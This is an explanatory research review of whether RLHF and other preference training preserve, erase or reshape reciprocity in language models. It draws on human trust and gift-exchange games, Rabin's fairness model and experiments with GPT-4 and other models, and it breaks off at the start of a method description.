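# Do preference-trained language models internalise human reciprocity norms?

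## Reciprocity in people and the games that measure it

Reciprocity means responding to kind acts with kindness and to unkind acts with unkindness, at some personal sacrifice. Positive reciprocity means rewarding a kind partner, as when a traveller tips well in a restaurant she will never visit again. Negative reciprocity means punishing an unkind partner or withdrawing from them, as when a customer spends an evening on a complaint that will bring no refund. A reciprocity norm is the shared expectation that people will behave this way. Economists have measured such behaviour for decades with short games played for real money.

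Researchers now have large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. These models learn first from human writing, which contains many examples of people returning favours and retaliating, and then from human judgments about which replies are better. They could learn the reciprocity norm from either source. They may also have learned a simpler habit of being generous to everyone, which looks like reciprocity in many games.

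Different motives for returning a favour can look alike in people too. Suppose Ann and Ben each start with $10. Ben gives up $5, an experimenter triples it, and Ann, who now has $25 to Ben's $5, sends $7 back. Ann may be an altruist who values Ben's income and would have sent the money even if she had become rich by winning a lottery. She may dislike inequality and want to narrow the gap, however it arose. Or she may expect to meet Ben again tomorrow and want him to stay generous. Collins, in *Reciprocity*, calls this last motive instrumental reciprocity and distinguishes it from intrinsic reciprocity, which persists when there is nothing to gain later. Only intrinsic reciprocity fits the definition above, because someone with the instrumental motive expects to recover the money later.

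The economist James Cox defined the distinction in a way that an experiment can test. In Cox (2000), *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, Ann's repayment counts as positive reciprocity if it gives Ben a gain and if Ann would have preferred some other available option had Ben not trusted her first. Applying the definition requires comparing what Ann does with what she would have done with the same money but without Ben's earlier trust.

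### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

A selfish player, in what follows, cares only about her own money and assumes that everyone else does too.

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the trust game, which they called the investment game, in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Two anonymous players each receive $10. The sender passes any part of her $10 to the receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The return ratio is the share of the money received that the receiver sends back, or y/(mx), where x is the amount passed, m is the multiplier and y is the amount returned. A selfish sender passes nothing because she expects a selfish receiver to return nothing, so the pair leaves with $20 instead of a possible $40.

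In the gift-exchange game, an employer offers a wage, and a worker who accepts it then chooses how hard to work. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, describe it as a market in which sellers choose the quality of a good, and note that the sellers can be read as workers and quality as effort. The employer earns (v − w) × e, where v is a fixed value, w the wage and e the effort. The worker earns w − f − c(e), where f is a fixed cost of taking the job and c(e) a cost that rises with effort. Nobody can enforce more than the minimum effort, so a selfish worker supplies the minimum at any wage. Because there are more workers than jobs, a selfish employer pays no more than f.

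In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Because the recipient has done nothing beforehand and can do nothing afterwards, whatever the dictator gives reflects altruism, dislike of inequality or some rule of good manners. This makes the game the natural control for the other games.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers as little as possible. Rejecting a positive offer costs the responder money, which makes this the simplest game in which negative reciprocity can appear.

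In punishment games, players can penalise others more directly, by spending their own money to reduce someone else's. Experimenters often add this stage to a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, and the experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it out equally. A selfish player pays nothing in, and she never punishes, since punishing costs money and brings none back.

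The sequential prisoner's dilemma reduces all this to two choices. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second sees that choice before choosing between the same two options. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection for both players, but the second always earns more by defecting, whatever the first has done. If both are selfish, both defect. The game is useful because it shows how the second player responds to both cooperation and defection. Someone who cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection may be reciprocating. Someone who cooperates after either is an unconditional cooperator, which is a sign of generosity rather than reciprocity.

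### What people do

People do not play these games as selfish players would. Of the 32 senders in the first trust game, 30 sent some money and five sent all of it, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics. Senders sent $5.16 on average and receivers returned $4.66, a return ratio of 0.30. Few receivers returned close to the average. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent.

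Berg and colleagues then gave a new group of players a summary of what the first group had done. The average amount sent barely changed, at $5.36, but the average return rose to $6.46, and returns tracked the amounts sent more closely. Players who know how others have behaved may reciprocate more, which matters for language models because their training data includes descriptions of this game.

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, report the mean return ratio from that meta-analysis as 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. This mean is the standard human benchmark for language models. The return ratio is the share of the multiplied transfer that the receiver sends back, so a sender breaks even at 1/m, where m is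 the multiplier. When transfers are tripled, that is one third. At 0.372, the sender gets back about $1.12 for each dollar sent. If both players started with equal sums, the receiver would have to return two thirds for them to end up equally well off.

So the typical receiver returns slightly more than the sender sent and keeps most of the gain. Even the sender's small profit is uncertain. According to *Trust games*, receivers return less when the multiplier is lower, so a figure pooled across multipliers only roughly describes games that triple the amount sent. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) also points out that senders lost money on average in the 1995 experiment and in many later ones.

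Gift exchange looks more robust. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl reported the first experiments of this kind in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (1993). Buyers offered prices well above the market-clearing level in the expectation of high quality, and sellers on average delivered it. After twelve trading periods, the average price was still above the level predicted for selfish traders. That result left open why the buyers were so generous. They might have been altruists, or they might have feared that sellers would reject a low offer. In the 1998 experiment, Fehr and colleagues had the same buyers trade under two sets of rules. When sellers could choose quality, buyers paid more than twice the lowest price that a selfish seller would accept. When the experimenter fixed the quality, those buyers pushed prices down towards that minimum. The buyers had paid more because they expected higher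 quality in return, and the sellers provided it.

*Labor Contracts, Gift-Exchange and Reference Wages* (Bejarano, Corgnet and Gómez-Miñambres, 2021) lists studies in which the size of the gift-exchange effect varies with the worker's character, the length of the job, the timing of the raise and what workers know about profits or colleagues' pay.

In the ultimatum game, proposers typically offer about 40% of the sum, and responders usually reject offers they consider too low. Cox and Cary Deck ran an experiment, summarised by EconPort, with a two-choice version of the trust game. In it, 17 first players trusted their partners, and 13 of the 17 partners took the money rather than reciprocating.

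### Reciprocity or generosity

None of the trust game averages above shows reciprocity by Cox's definition, because an altruist would also have sent money back. To isolate reciprocity, Cox compared three games in a study published in 2004, and EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* describes the design. One group plays the ordinary trust game. In the second game, receivers cannot send money back, so senders cannot be giving out of trust. In the third, the experimenter gives the players the same unequal sums that the first group's senders had created, and the "receivers" may give some of theirs away. They have the same money and options as receivers in the ordinary game, but no one has done them a kindness, so any extra that receivers give in the ordinary game is reciprocity.

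Senders gave about $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 when the receiver could not return any money, the human figures that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) use for comparison in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*. Receivers returned $4.94 on average when a sender had trusted them and $2.06 when none had. By that measure, a little over 40% of what receivers returned was generosity and the rest was reciprocity. Individuals again varied widely. EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Investment Game* records that, of the 13 receivers who got the maximum of $30, four kept it all and three returned $20.

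This is the cleanest evidence for positive reciprocity in the trust game, but it has not replicated well. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the three games with online workers and stakes of one dollar instead of ten. Senders behaved as in 2004, but receivers gave nearly as much when nobody had trusted them as when a sender had.

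| Experiment | Mean sent | Returned after a choice to trust | Returned when the sender had no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, 2000 draft | $6.00 | $7.17 (ratio 0.40) | $5.10 (0.28) |
| Cox's 2004 experiment | $5.97 | $4.94 (0.28) | $2.06 (0.12) |
| Mayo and colleagues | $0.62 | $0.63 (0.34) | $0.54 (0.29) |

The online experiment had only 32 pairs in each of the two games that test the receivers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, ran the design again with American adults recruited online and also replicated the senders' trust but not the receivers' reciprocity. Cox's own 2000 draft, which used different data, attributed only a third of the returns to reciprocity.

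The gift-exchange results and much of ordinary life suggest that people do reciprocate. The replications, however, undermine the use of a return ratio as a measure of reciprocity. A language model that returns 37% of what it receives has matched a human average, but much of that average, perhaps most of it, is generosity rather than reciprocity.

### Kindness as intention

Theories based only on people's final payoffs can explain a surprising amount. Fehr and colleagues show that a worker who cares more about her employer's income as her own income rises will respond to high wages with high effort, even if she ignores her employer's motives. Such theories have trouble explaining the results of a variant of the ultimatum game that Collins describes, in which the proposer offers to keep $8 and give $2. Responders tend to reject this offer when the proposer's only alternative was an even $5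 split, but tend to accept it when the only alternative was for the proposer to keep all $10. The offer's payoffs are the same in both cases, so the responder must be reacting to what the proposer could have done instead.

Matthew Rabin's 1993 paper *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* turned this thought into mathematics. Call the responder player 1 and the proposer player 2. Player 1 chooses so as to maximise

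U₁ = π₁ + f₂ × (1 + f₁)

where U₁ is her overall satisfaction, π₁ is her material payoff, f₂ is how kind she believes player 2 is being to her, and f₁ is how kind she is being to player 2. When f₂ is positive she gains by being kind in return. When f₂ is negative she gains by being unkind. When it is zero only the money counts.

Kindness is a position on a scale. For player 2's kindness to player 1,

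f₂ = (π₁ − E₁) / (H₁ − L₁)

Here π₁ is the payoff that player 2's choice gives player 1 if player 1 acts as player 2 is thought to expect. H₁ and L₁ are the most and the least that player 2 could have given her. E₁ is the equitable payoff, halfway between H₁ and the lowest payoff that player 2 could have given her, excluding options that hurt one player and help neither. If player 2 could have given her only one payoff, f₂ is defined as zero. The formula for f₁ is the same with the roles exchanged.

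Suppose the proposer made the $2 offer expecting the responder to accept it. If the alternative was to offer $5, then H₁ is 5, L₁ is 2 and E₁ is 3.5, so f₂ = (2 − 3.5)/3 = −½ and the $2 offer is unkind. If the alternative was to offer nothing, then H₁ is 2, L₁ is 0 and E₁ is 1, so f₂ = (2 − 1)/2 = +½ and the same offer is kind.

Let X be the weight the responder puts on a dollar relative to the satisfaction of treating people as they deserve. Accepting gives the proposer the most she can give without waste, so f₁ is 0. Rejecting leaves the proposer with nothing, so f₁ is −1. After the insulting offer, accepting yields 2X − ½ and rejecting yields 0 + (−½)(1 − 1) = 0, so she rejects whenever X is below ¼. After the kind offer, accepting yields 2X + ½ and rejecting still yields 0, so she accepts. If a coin had picked the offer, f₂ would be 0 and she would take the $2.

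Rabin's formula applies only to games in which players choose simultaneously. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger later extended the approach to games in which players take turns, such as the trust game. The formula also implies that reciprocity fades as stakes grow, because the kindness term is bounded while the monetary payoffs are not. But Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2021) note in *Classical and Belief-Based Gift Exchange Models* that gift exchange persists when stakes are large.

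Whether people track intentions is less clear than the $2 example suggests. Cox reviews several experiments that took the choice away from the first player. In one, responders in an ultimatum game rejected fewer low offers when a random device had made the offer, but not significantly fewer when an outside party had. In a gift-exchange experiment, second players gave somewhat more when the first player had not chosen. Dhami and colleagues found that workers exert more effort when they learn that the firm expects more of them, apparently out of guilt about letting someone down. Intention matters in some games, while in others people seem to feel obliged to return a gift regardless of why it was given.

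### Language models and the meaning of "internalised"

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training makes the real continuations more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on written examples of good assistant replies. Preference training adjusts it further towards replies that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between replies, train a second model to predict which reply people favour, and adjust the language model to score well by that prediction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without the second model. A tuned model is one that has been through SFT, preference training or both, and a checkpoint is a saved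 version from one stage. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out which stage produced a behaviour. Comparing a base model with a finished commercial assistant is less informative, because developers often add other training, for instance on programming problems with checkable answers.

For people, internalising a norm means keeping to it when nobody is watching and they expect nothing in return. Berg and colleagues hid the players' identities even from the experimenters to exclude reputation and fear of punishment as motives. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Sociology*, interprets the results of many such games as a sign that people have internalised social values that shape their goals. A language model has no reputation to protect in the ordinary sense, and its reply costs it no money. For a model, internalising reciprocity therefore has to mean showing a certain pattern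 of behaviour, which four tests define precisely.

1. The response depends on what the partner did. A receiver who returns half of everything sends more dollars to a generous sender than to a mean one, yet follows the same rule with both. The evidence has to come from a return ratio that changes with the partner's conduct, or from a second player who cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection. Generosity that stays the same after a betrayal is unconditional cooperation.

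2. The response depends on the partner's intention. The experimenter holds the money constant and varies how it came about, with a chosen gift in one version and a coin toss or a forced move in the other. Cox's third game is a test of this kind. Human results here are mixed enough that a weak effect in a language model would not set it apart from people.

3. The response survives when no future gain is possible. The game has one round, the partner is anonymous and the model has been told so. Cooperation that appears only in repeated games may be strategy, as it can be with tit-for-tat, the rule of copying a partner's last move.

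4. The response carries over to new wordings and settings. A model can reproduce the usual trust game result because it has read the literature, much as Berg and colleagues' second group had read about the first. The pattern should therefore persist when the experimenter renames the game, changes the currency or replaces the money with favours between colleagues. The level need not stay fixed, since it does not in people: Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier meta-analysis of 84 trust games, traced about 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to changes in experimental procedure. What should persist is the difference between how the model treats a kind partner and an unkind one.

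## How human feedback could strengthen or weaken reciprocity

A base model can reproduce both positive and negative reciprocity because it has learned from human writing. If a man in a story lends his neighbour a ladder, the model is more likely to write that she returns the favour, and if he poisons her dog, that she takes revenge. But the model has no fixed way of behaving, because the likely response to an insult depends on whether the insulted character is a monk or a gangster.

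Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to play a single character, the assistant. Developers select training examples for helpful, polished replies, as Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. The assistant in these examples typically thanks a friendly user and stays patient with a hostile one. Learning to imitate these replies could make retaliation rare before raters compare any replies.

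Preference training rewards the replies that raters approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue that people approve of cooperative and fair behaviour but in practice bluff and retaliate. Preference training would then teach a model how people think one should behave. Shapira and colleagues report that base models predict people's choices in repeated games better than tuned models do. Reciprocity could still survive, since most people approve of gratitude and some approve of standing up to a bully.

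### How preference training changes the odds

In RLHF, the model that predicts raters' choices is called the reward model, and the score it gives a reply is that reply's reward. If two replies to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A reward lead of one unit means that raters choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Training then raises the model's average reward while penalising it for drifting from its starting point, usually the SFT model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so a smaller β lets the model drift further.

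For a single prompt, training maximises the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where y is a reply, π₀(y) its probability under the starting model and π(y) its probability after training. At the best solution this quantity is the same for every reply, since otherwise moving a little probability from a worse reply to a better one would raise the average. Solving for π gives a standard result, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) discuss in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*:

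π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In theory, training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, though in practice training only approximates it.

Suppose a model that has just been insulted retaliates 40% of the time and stays courteous 60% of the time. Staying courteous earns one more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight on courtesy by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, raising it from 0.60 to 4.43, while the weight on retaliation stays at 0.40. After renormalising, the model retaliates 0.40/(0.40 + 4.43) of the time, or about 8%. Raters in this example would choose the retaliatory reply 27% of the time, so the trained model retaliates much less often than they would choose. With β at 0.1, it would retaliate in only about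 three cases in 100,000.

Reciprocity, however, is a difference between how the model treats two partners. Say the same model is courteous 90% of the time to someone who has been kind. If courtesy earns the same extra unit there, it rises to 98.5% after kindness and 91.7% after an insult. The gap between the two partners shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 7. But the odds of courtesy were six times higher after kindness before training, and they are still six times higher afterwards. In general,

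log-odds gap after training = log-odds gap before training + (K − U)/β

K is the extra reward for courtesy after a kind act, and U is the extra reward for courtesy after an unkind one. Raters who value courtesy equally in both cases do not change the log-odds gap, though they can make the resulting difference in behaviour almost too small to notice. Training erodes reciprocity if raters care more about courtesy when the user is rude, which makes U larger than K. It strengthens reciprocity if raters think a rude user deserves a cold answer, which makes U smaller than K.

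### Preference collapse

The starting model also limits what raters can change. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which training almost eliminates a minority preference, "preference collapse". With two possible replies and β equal to 1, the tuned model matches the raters' split only if the starting model gave both replies equal probability. If the starting model never produces one of the replies, no amount of reward can make the tuned model produce it. These limits apply even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

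SFT could therefore determine how often a model retaliates before preference training begins. Suppose SFT has cut retaliation to 1%. The tuned model would still retaliate 1% of the time if raters split evenly between courtesy and retaliation, and less than 3% of the time if 73% of them favoured retaliation. An assistant's low rate of retaliation after preference training may thus reflect the SFT examples more than the raters' preferences.

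Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' relative probabilities for the two replies clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. A different penalty, which favours varied replies, brought the tuned models 29% to 41% closer to the reward models' preferences by the study's measure. The researchers suspect that reply length explains much of the imbalance, because a reply's probability falls roughly exponentially as it gets longer. That weakens the case for collapse in a trait like retaliation, because a model can strongly favour one sentence over another and still divide its replies fairly evenly between courteous and hostile ones.

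### What raters and reward models prefer

K and U have to be measured, and direct evidence is scarce. The closest study, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019), predates modern assistants. Cercas Curry and Rieser sent 109 abusive messages, most of them sexual, to systems including Alexa, Siri and several older chatbots, and collected 2,441 replies. Then 472 crowd workers rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, with scores normalised to run from 0 to 1.

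| Reply to abuse | All abuse | Questions about gender and sexuality | Sexualised insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.491 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.422 | 0.465 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.404 | 0.453 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.327 |

Raters wanted neither revenge nor unlimited friendliness. Flirting scored almost as badly as insulting the user back, and the two best-rated replies both withhold what the user asked for, which is a mild form of negative reciprocity. Raters also found telling the user off more acceptable after an insult than after an intrusive question. The differences are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, and the study had no polite users for comparison. A polite refusal may also be the right answer to an improper request, whoever makes it.

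Larger preference datasets contain far more votes, but studies of them mostly describe the replies and not how the user behaved. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for features that predict which reply raters prefer. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations between crowd workers and an assistant, a neutral tone without profanity raised a reply's predicted chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. Ignoring a user's thanks lowered it by about 5 points. That effect is small, and the feature appeared in only 4% of pairs, but it is one of the few signs that raters want an assistant to respond to a kind act. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that raters in HH-RLHF rejected toxic replies more often, but that politeness and sentiment had little influence on their own.

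Tastes also differ between groups of raters. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, liked an informal tone, while raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations often about contested values, disliked it. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined earlier votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. In small talk and discussions of values, friendliness was among the three properties that helped a reply most, while politeness was among the three that helped least. Politeness was also among the bottom three for queries that automatic filters had marked as unsafe or toxic. These queries are the closest match in the data to messages from rude users, but they include dangerous requests as well as insults.

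Ratings of replies to abuse may depend as much on who votes as on the reply. Cercas Curry and Rieser's raters judged replies to abuse that someone else had written. On LMArena and in PRISM, the person who wrote the message also chooses between the replies, so abusive users vote on how the model should treat them, and they have little reason to reward a scolding. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request on LMArena cut a reply's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that the refused requests were often ones a model should refuse.

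Reward models may exaggerate this. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model repeatedly on different subsets of PRISM and of Community Alignment, another dataset in which users rate replies to their own messages. The reward models easily predicted people's choices in unseen pairs when people had preferred a reply that complied with the request. They did much worse when people had preferred a refusal, and largely had to memorise those cases. A reward model with this weakness would undervalue an assistant that withdrew from an abusive user, even if raters had approved.

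Other training signals favour warmth in general. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a system that scores replies against rules such as keeping a respectful and polite tone. In one example, a user asks the model to play the sarcastic Chandler from *Friends* and greets him, and the system picks the cheerful reply over the sarcastic one. Such a rule applies equally to every user. Even without explicit rules, the chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) became more polite, cheerful and supportive after training on signals such as users' laughter, positive sentiment and the length of the conversation.

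Warmth can also look like gratitude. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had received a "love" reaction from the user. The replies it scored highest were often emotional farewells, including one that began with "You're welcome" and told the user they were loved. A user who says thank you and gets this reply may feel that the assistant has repaid their kindness, but if the model says goodbye to everyone this way, its warmth doesn't depend on how they treated it.

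The available evidence suggests that raters and reward models strongly disfavour insults and moderately favour warmth. It does not establish how far either preference depends on the user's behaviour, because none of these studies asks raters to compare the same two replies after a polite message and after a rude one. That comparison would measure K and U directly.

### Three predictions

Given that uncertainty, training could affect reciprocity in three ways. It could remove negative reciprocity and keep positive reciprocity, because raters dislike revenge but enjoy seeing an assistant return a kindness. It could replace both with unconditional cooperation, because SFT examples show courtesy towards everyone and raters prefer it. Or it could change what the assistant expresses but leave its knowledge of reciprocity intact, so that the old pattern returns under some conditions.

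An experimenter can separate the first two accounts by measuring how often a model cooperates after a kind act, after an unkind act and when the partner has done nothing. These figures are invented for illustration:

| | After a kind act | No earlier act | After an unkind act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Only positive reciprocity survives | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 99% | 99% | 99% |

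Without the middle column, a model that rewards kindness but never punishes looks the same as one that does both weakly. A model that already cooperates 99% of the time can hardly reward a kind partner by cooperating more. The experimenter can then lower the model's payoff for cooperating, or let it choose an amount to give, as the receiver does in a trust game. If the model's probabilities are available, the log-odds of cooperation show whether it has stopped distinguishing between partners or whether training has only pushed its cooperation rates with all of them close to 100%.

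If training has changed only what the model expresses, its ordinary behaviour could match either of the last two rows. To find out, researchers would have to change the conditions, for example by asking the model to predict what a typical person would do, having it play a character, or removing the chat format. Accurate predictions would show only that the model knows the norm. It would be stronger evidence if a small change inside the model, or a little further training, made the assistant itself treat kind and unkind partners differently again. The hostility would have to be aimed at unkind partners, since becoming ruder to everyone would not show reciprocity.

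Research on other traits makes this account plausible. Anand and colleagues compared the internal activity of tuned models with that of their base models, averaged the difference into a single direction and removed that direction while the tuned models wrote. In 8 of 11 models, the share of texts that one detector flagged as AI-written fell by at least 73 percentage points. In two others it fell by less than six points, so removing a single direction does not always undo the shift. Li and colleagues asked base and tuned models to choose between pairs of replies and estimated how much each property of a reply influenced the choice. For nine of ten base models, these estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.84 with those for the tuned versions. The tuned models mostly kept their base models' preferences but expressed them much more confidently. Writing style and preferences between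 replies are quite different from reciprocity, however, and a model could keep those preferences while losing any tendency to treat unkind partners differently.

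## Whether tuned models repay trust and generosity

If preference training leaves positive reciprocity intact, a tuned model should give more to someone who has just trusted it than it would give the same person otherwise. Few experiments test this. Most make the model the sender, whose transfer can show trust or generosity, but only the receiver can reciprocate. Nearly all the models tested were also already fully trained as assistants, so the results show how tuned models behave but not which stage of training is responsible.

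### Models as senders

In the best-known early study, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 53 people, each with a name, age, job and background, and then asked GPT-4 and ten other models to play the sender as each of these characters. Most of the models sent money. One of GPT-4's characters sent all $10 out of faith in human goodness, while another, an analyst, sent only $5 because the other player was a stranger.

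To test how much of this money depended on the hope of repayment, Xie and colleagues also ran a dictator game in which the experimenter still tripled the transfer but the receiver could send nothing back. GPT-4's average transfer fell about 9%, from $6.9 to $6.3, so most of what it sent did not depend on repayment. In Cox's experiment, people cut their transfers by 40%. Xie and colleagues take GPT-4's drop as a sign that it anticipates reciprocity as people do. The direction does match, but the drop is about a quarter the size of the human one, and smaller models such as Llama-2-13B showed none.

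Xie and colleagues offered a choice between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome. When the outcome depended on another person's decision to repay trust, 72% of the characters GPT-4 played took the chance, but only 21% did when it was an ordinary gamble. The human figures are 54% and 29%. The odds were the same in both versions, so expecting a better return can't explain GPT-4's greater willingness to trust a person.

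Other work also distinguishes how much a sender gives from how much it expects back. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that senders may be acting from altruism, and found that models mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction of their budget. In *Social Priors* (2026), one model sent less but expected slightly more back after training on descriptions of antisocial users than after training on descriptions of prosocial users.

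A model's trust can also depend heavily on the goal it is given. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had six models send money for ten rounds to a simple program that always returned the same share. Each transfer was tripled, so when the program returned half, a sender who passed on all $10 each round would finish with $150, and one who sent nothing would finish with $100. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini earned 67% of the possible total, the same as a sender who sends nothing. In one transcript, o1-mini reasoned that a selfish receiver would keep everything, as if the game had a single round. DeepSeek-R1 tried small transfers, which proved profitable, and earned 90%. When o3-mini was told to be helpful instead, it earned 98%.

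The same model went from no trust to almost complete trust when a few words of its instructions changed. DeepSeek and OpenAI's models did differ, but in how well they planned ahead as senders. A program played the other side and repaid them at a fixed rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these models would return a favour.

### Models as receivers

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) placed ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in trust games to see how they act when self-interest competes with trust and reciprocity. In such a game, the test of a receiver's reciprocity is whether the share it returns changes with the sender's conduct.

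Repeated games run by Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows a fixed rule for sharing, although the researchers present the result as a similarity to human behaviour. In 14 of 16 pairs of GPT-4 characters, the share returned was stable, which they defined as changing by no more than 10% from one round to the next, excluding the last round. Senders who gave more got more dollars back because the receiver returned about the same share of a larger sum.

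Even a rising share would not settle the matter. Suppose only the sender starts with money, $10, and the receiver simply wants both players to finish equal. If the sender passes x, the sender is left with 10 − x and the receiver holds 3x. Equal payoffs require

10 − x + y = 3x − y, so y = 2x − 5

where y is the amount returned. A transfer of $3 then brings back $1, or 11% of what the receiver got, while a transfer of $10 brings back $15, or 50%. The share climbs steeply, and the receiver has paid no attention to anyone's kindness. If both players start with $10, the same wish for equality produces a flat two thirds. To find reciprocity, an experimenter has to hold the money constant and change what the partner did.

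### The same choice with and without a kind act

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested GPT-4 with short games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had designed for people. In each game, GPT-4 chose between two ways of dividing points. In the dictator version, no one moved before GPT-4. In the other versions, a partner had first given up a different outcome to let GPT-4 choose. A kind partner might have given up an outcome that gave her 750 points and GPT-4 none, while an unkind partner might have given up one that gave both players 550.

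Five of the choices appear both with and without a kind first move. The table shows how often GPT-4 picked the option better for the partner.

| Cost to GPT-4 | Gain to the partner | No earlier act | After a kind act | After an unkind act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 350 | 87% | 47% | 33% |
| 25 (from 400 to 375) | 350 | 7% | 0% or 7%, in two versions | 0% |
| 100 (from 600 to 500) | 400 | 20% | 0% | not tested |
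| 100 (from 700 to 600) | 400 | 80% | 0% | not tested |
| 400 (from 800 to 400) | 400 | 87% | 20% | 7% |

GPT-4 was never more generous to a partner who had been kind than to one who had done nothing, and in four of the five choices it was clearly less generous. Cox defines positive reciprocity by comparing a repayment with what the player would have given anyway, and by that definition GPT-4 showed the reverse. People behave very differently. In the first row, where the generous option cost them nothing, 94% of Charness and Rabin's players took it after a kind act.

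In the first and last rows, GPT-4 gave less after a kind act than in the neutral condition, and less still after an unkind one. A researcher who ran only the kind and unkind conditions would see only that GPT-4 gave more after the kind act, and would report reciprocity. The label "unkind" is also doubtful in the last row, where the partner had only declined to give GPT-4 800 points outright and left it free to take them.

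Leng and Yuan suspect that GPT-4 reasoned too poorly to understand what the partner's move meant. It may also have treated the dictator games as questions about fairness, and the games where another player had already moved as textbook exercises in strategy. It chose an equal split in three of the four dictator cases that offered one, but mostly took the larger payoff for itself once another player had moved. Telling GPT-4 that the partner belonged to its own group changed its choices far more than the partner's kindness did. In the last row, this raised how often it chose the equal split after a kind act from 20% to 100%.

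These rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs of each game, so the 13-point gaps between kind and unkind partners amount to only two runs. Leng and Yuan also set GPT-4 to give nearly the same answer each time, so 15 runs provide less evidence than 15 independent players would. Their text and table disagree in places. In the first row, the rate of generous choices after kindness is about 20% according to the text but works out to 47% from the table. Either figure is far below the 87% for a partner who had done nothing.

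Leng and Yuan later revised the paper and tested eight models: GPT-3.5, a newer GPT-4, four Llama models and two Mistral models. All except the smaller Mistral model were more generous towards a partner who had helped them than towards one who had misbehaved. The gap was largest in the two GPT models and reached up to 20 percentage points in the Llama models and the larger Mistral model. Because the comparison has no neutral partner, the gap could reflect reward, punishment or both. The result therefore doesn't establish a reversal of the first one, although it looks like one.

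The revised paper also tests how models respond to a partner who has helped or harmed somebody else. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and the larger Mistral model responded about as strongly as when the partner had helped or harmed them, whereas people usually care more about what was done to themselves. Leng and Yuan suggest that training may have taught models to be neutral about whose interests are involved. If so, these models reward good conduct in general rather than repaying a debt, although an assistant that did this would still treat kind and unkind users differently.

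### What models expect a receiver to return

The broadest comparison of recent models measures something else again. Yan and colleagues wanted each model's prior for the return ratio, meaning the range of ratios it would consider likely before seeing any evidence. Simply asking for a number might produce a figure remembered from a textbook. They used a method called iterated in-context learning, which repeatedly feeds a model's own estimate back to it as data:

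1. The researchers pick a starting return ratio, say 0.9.
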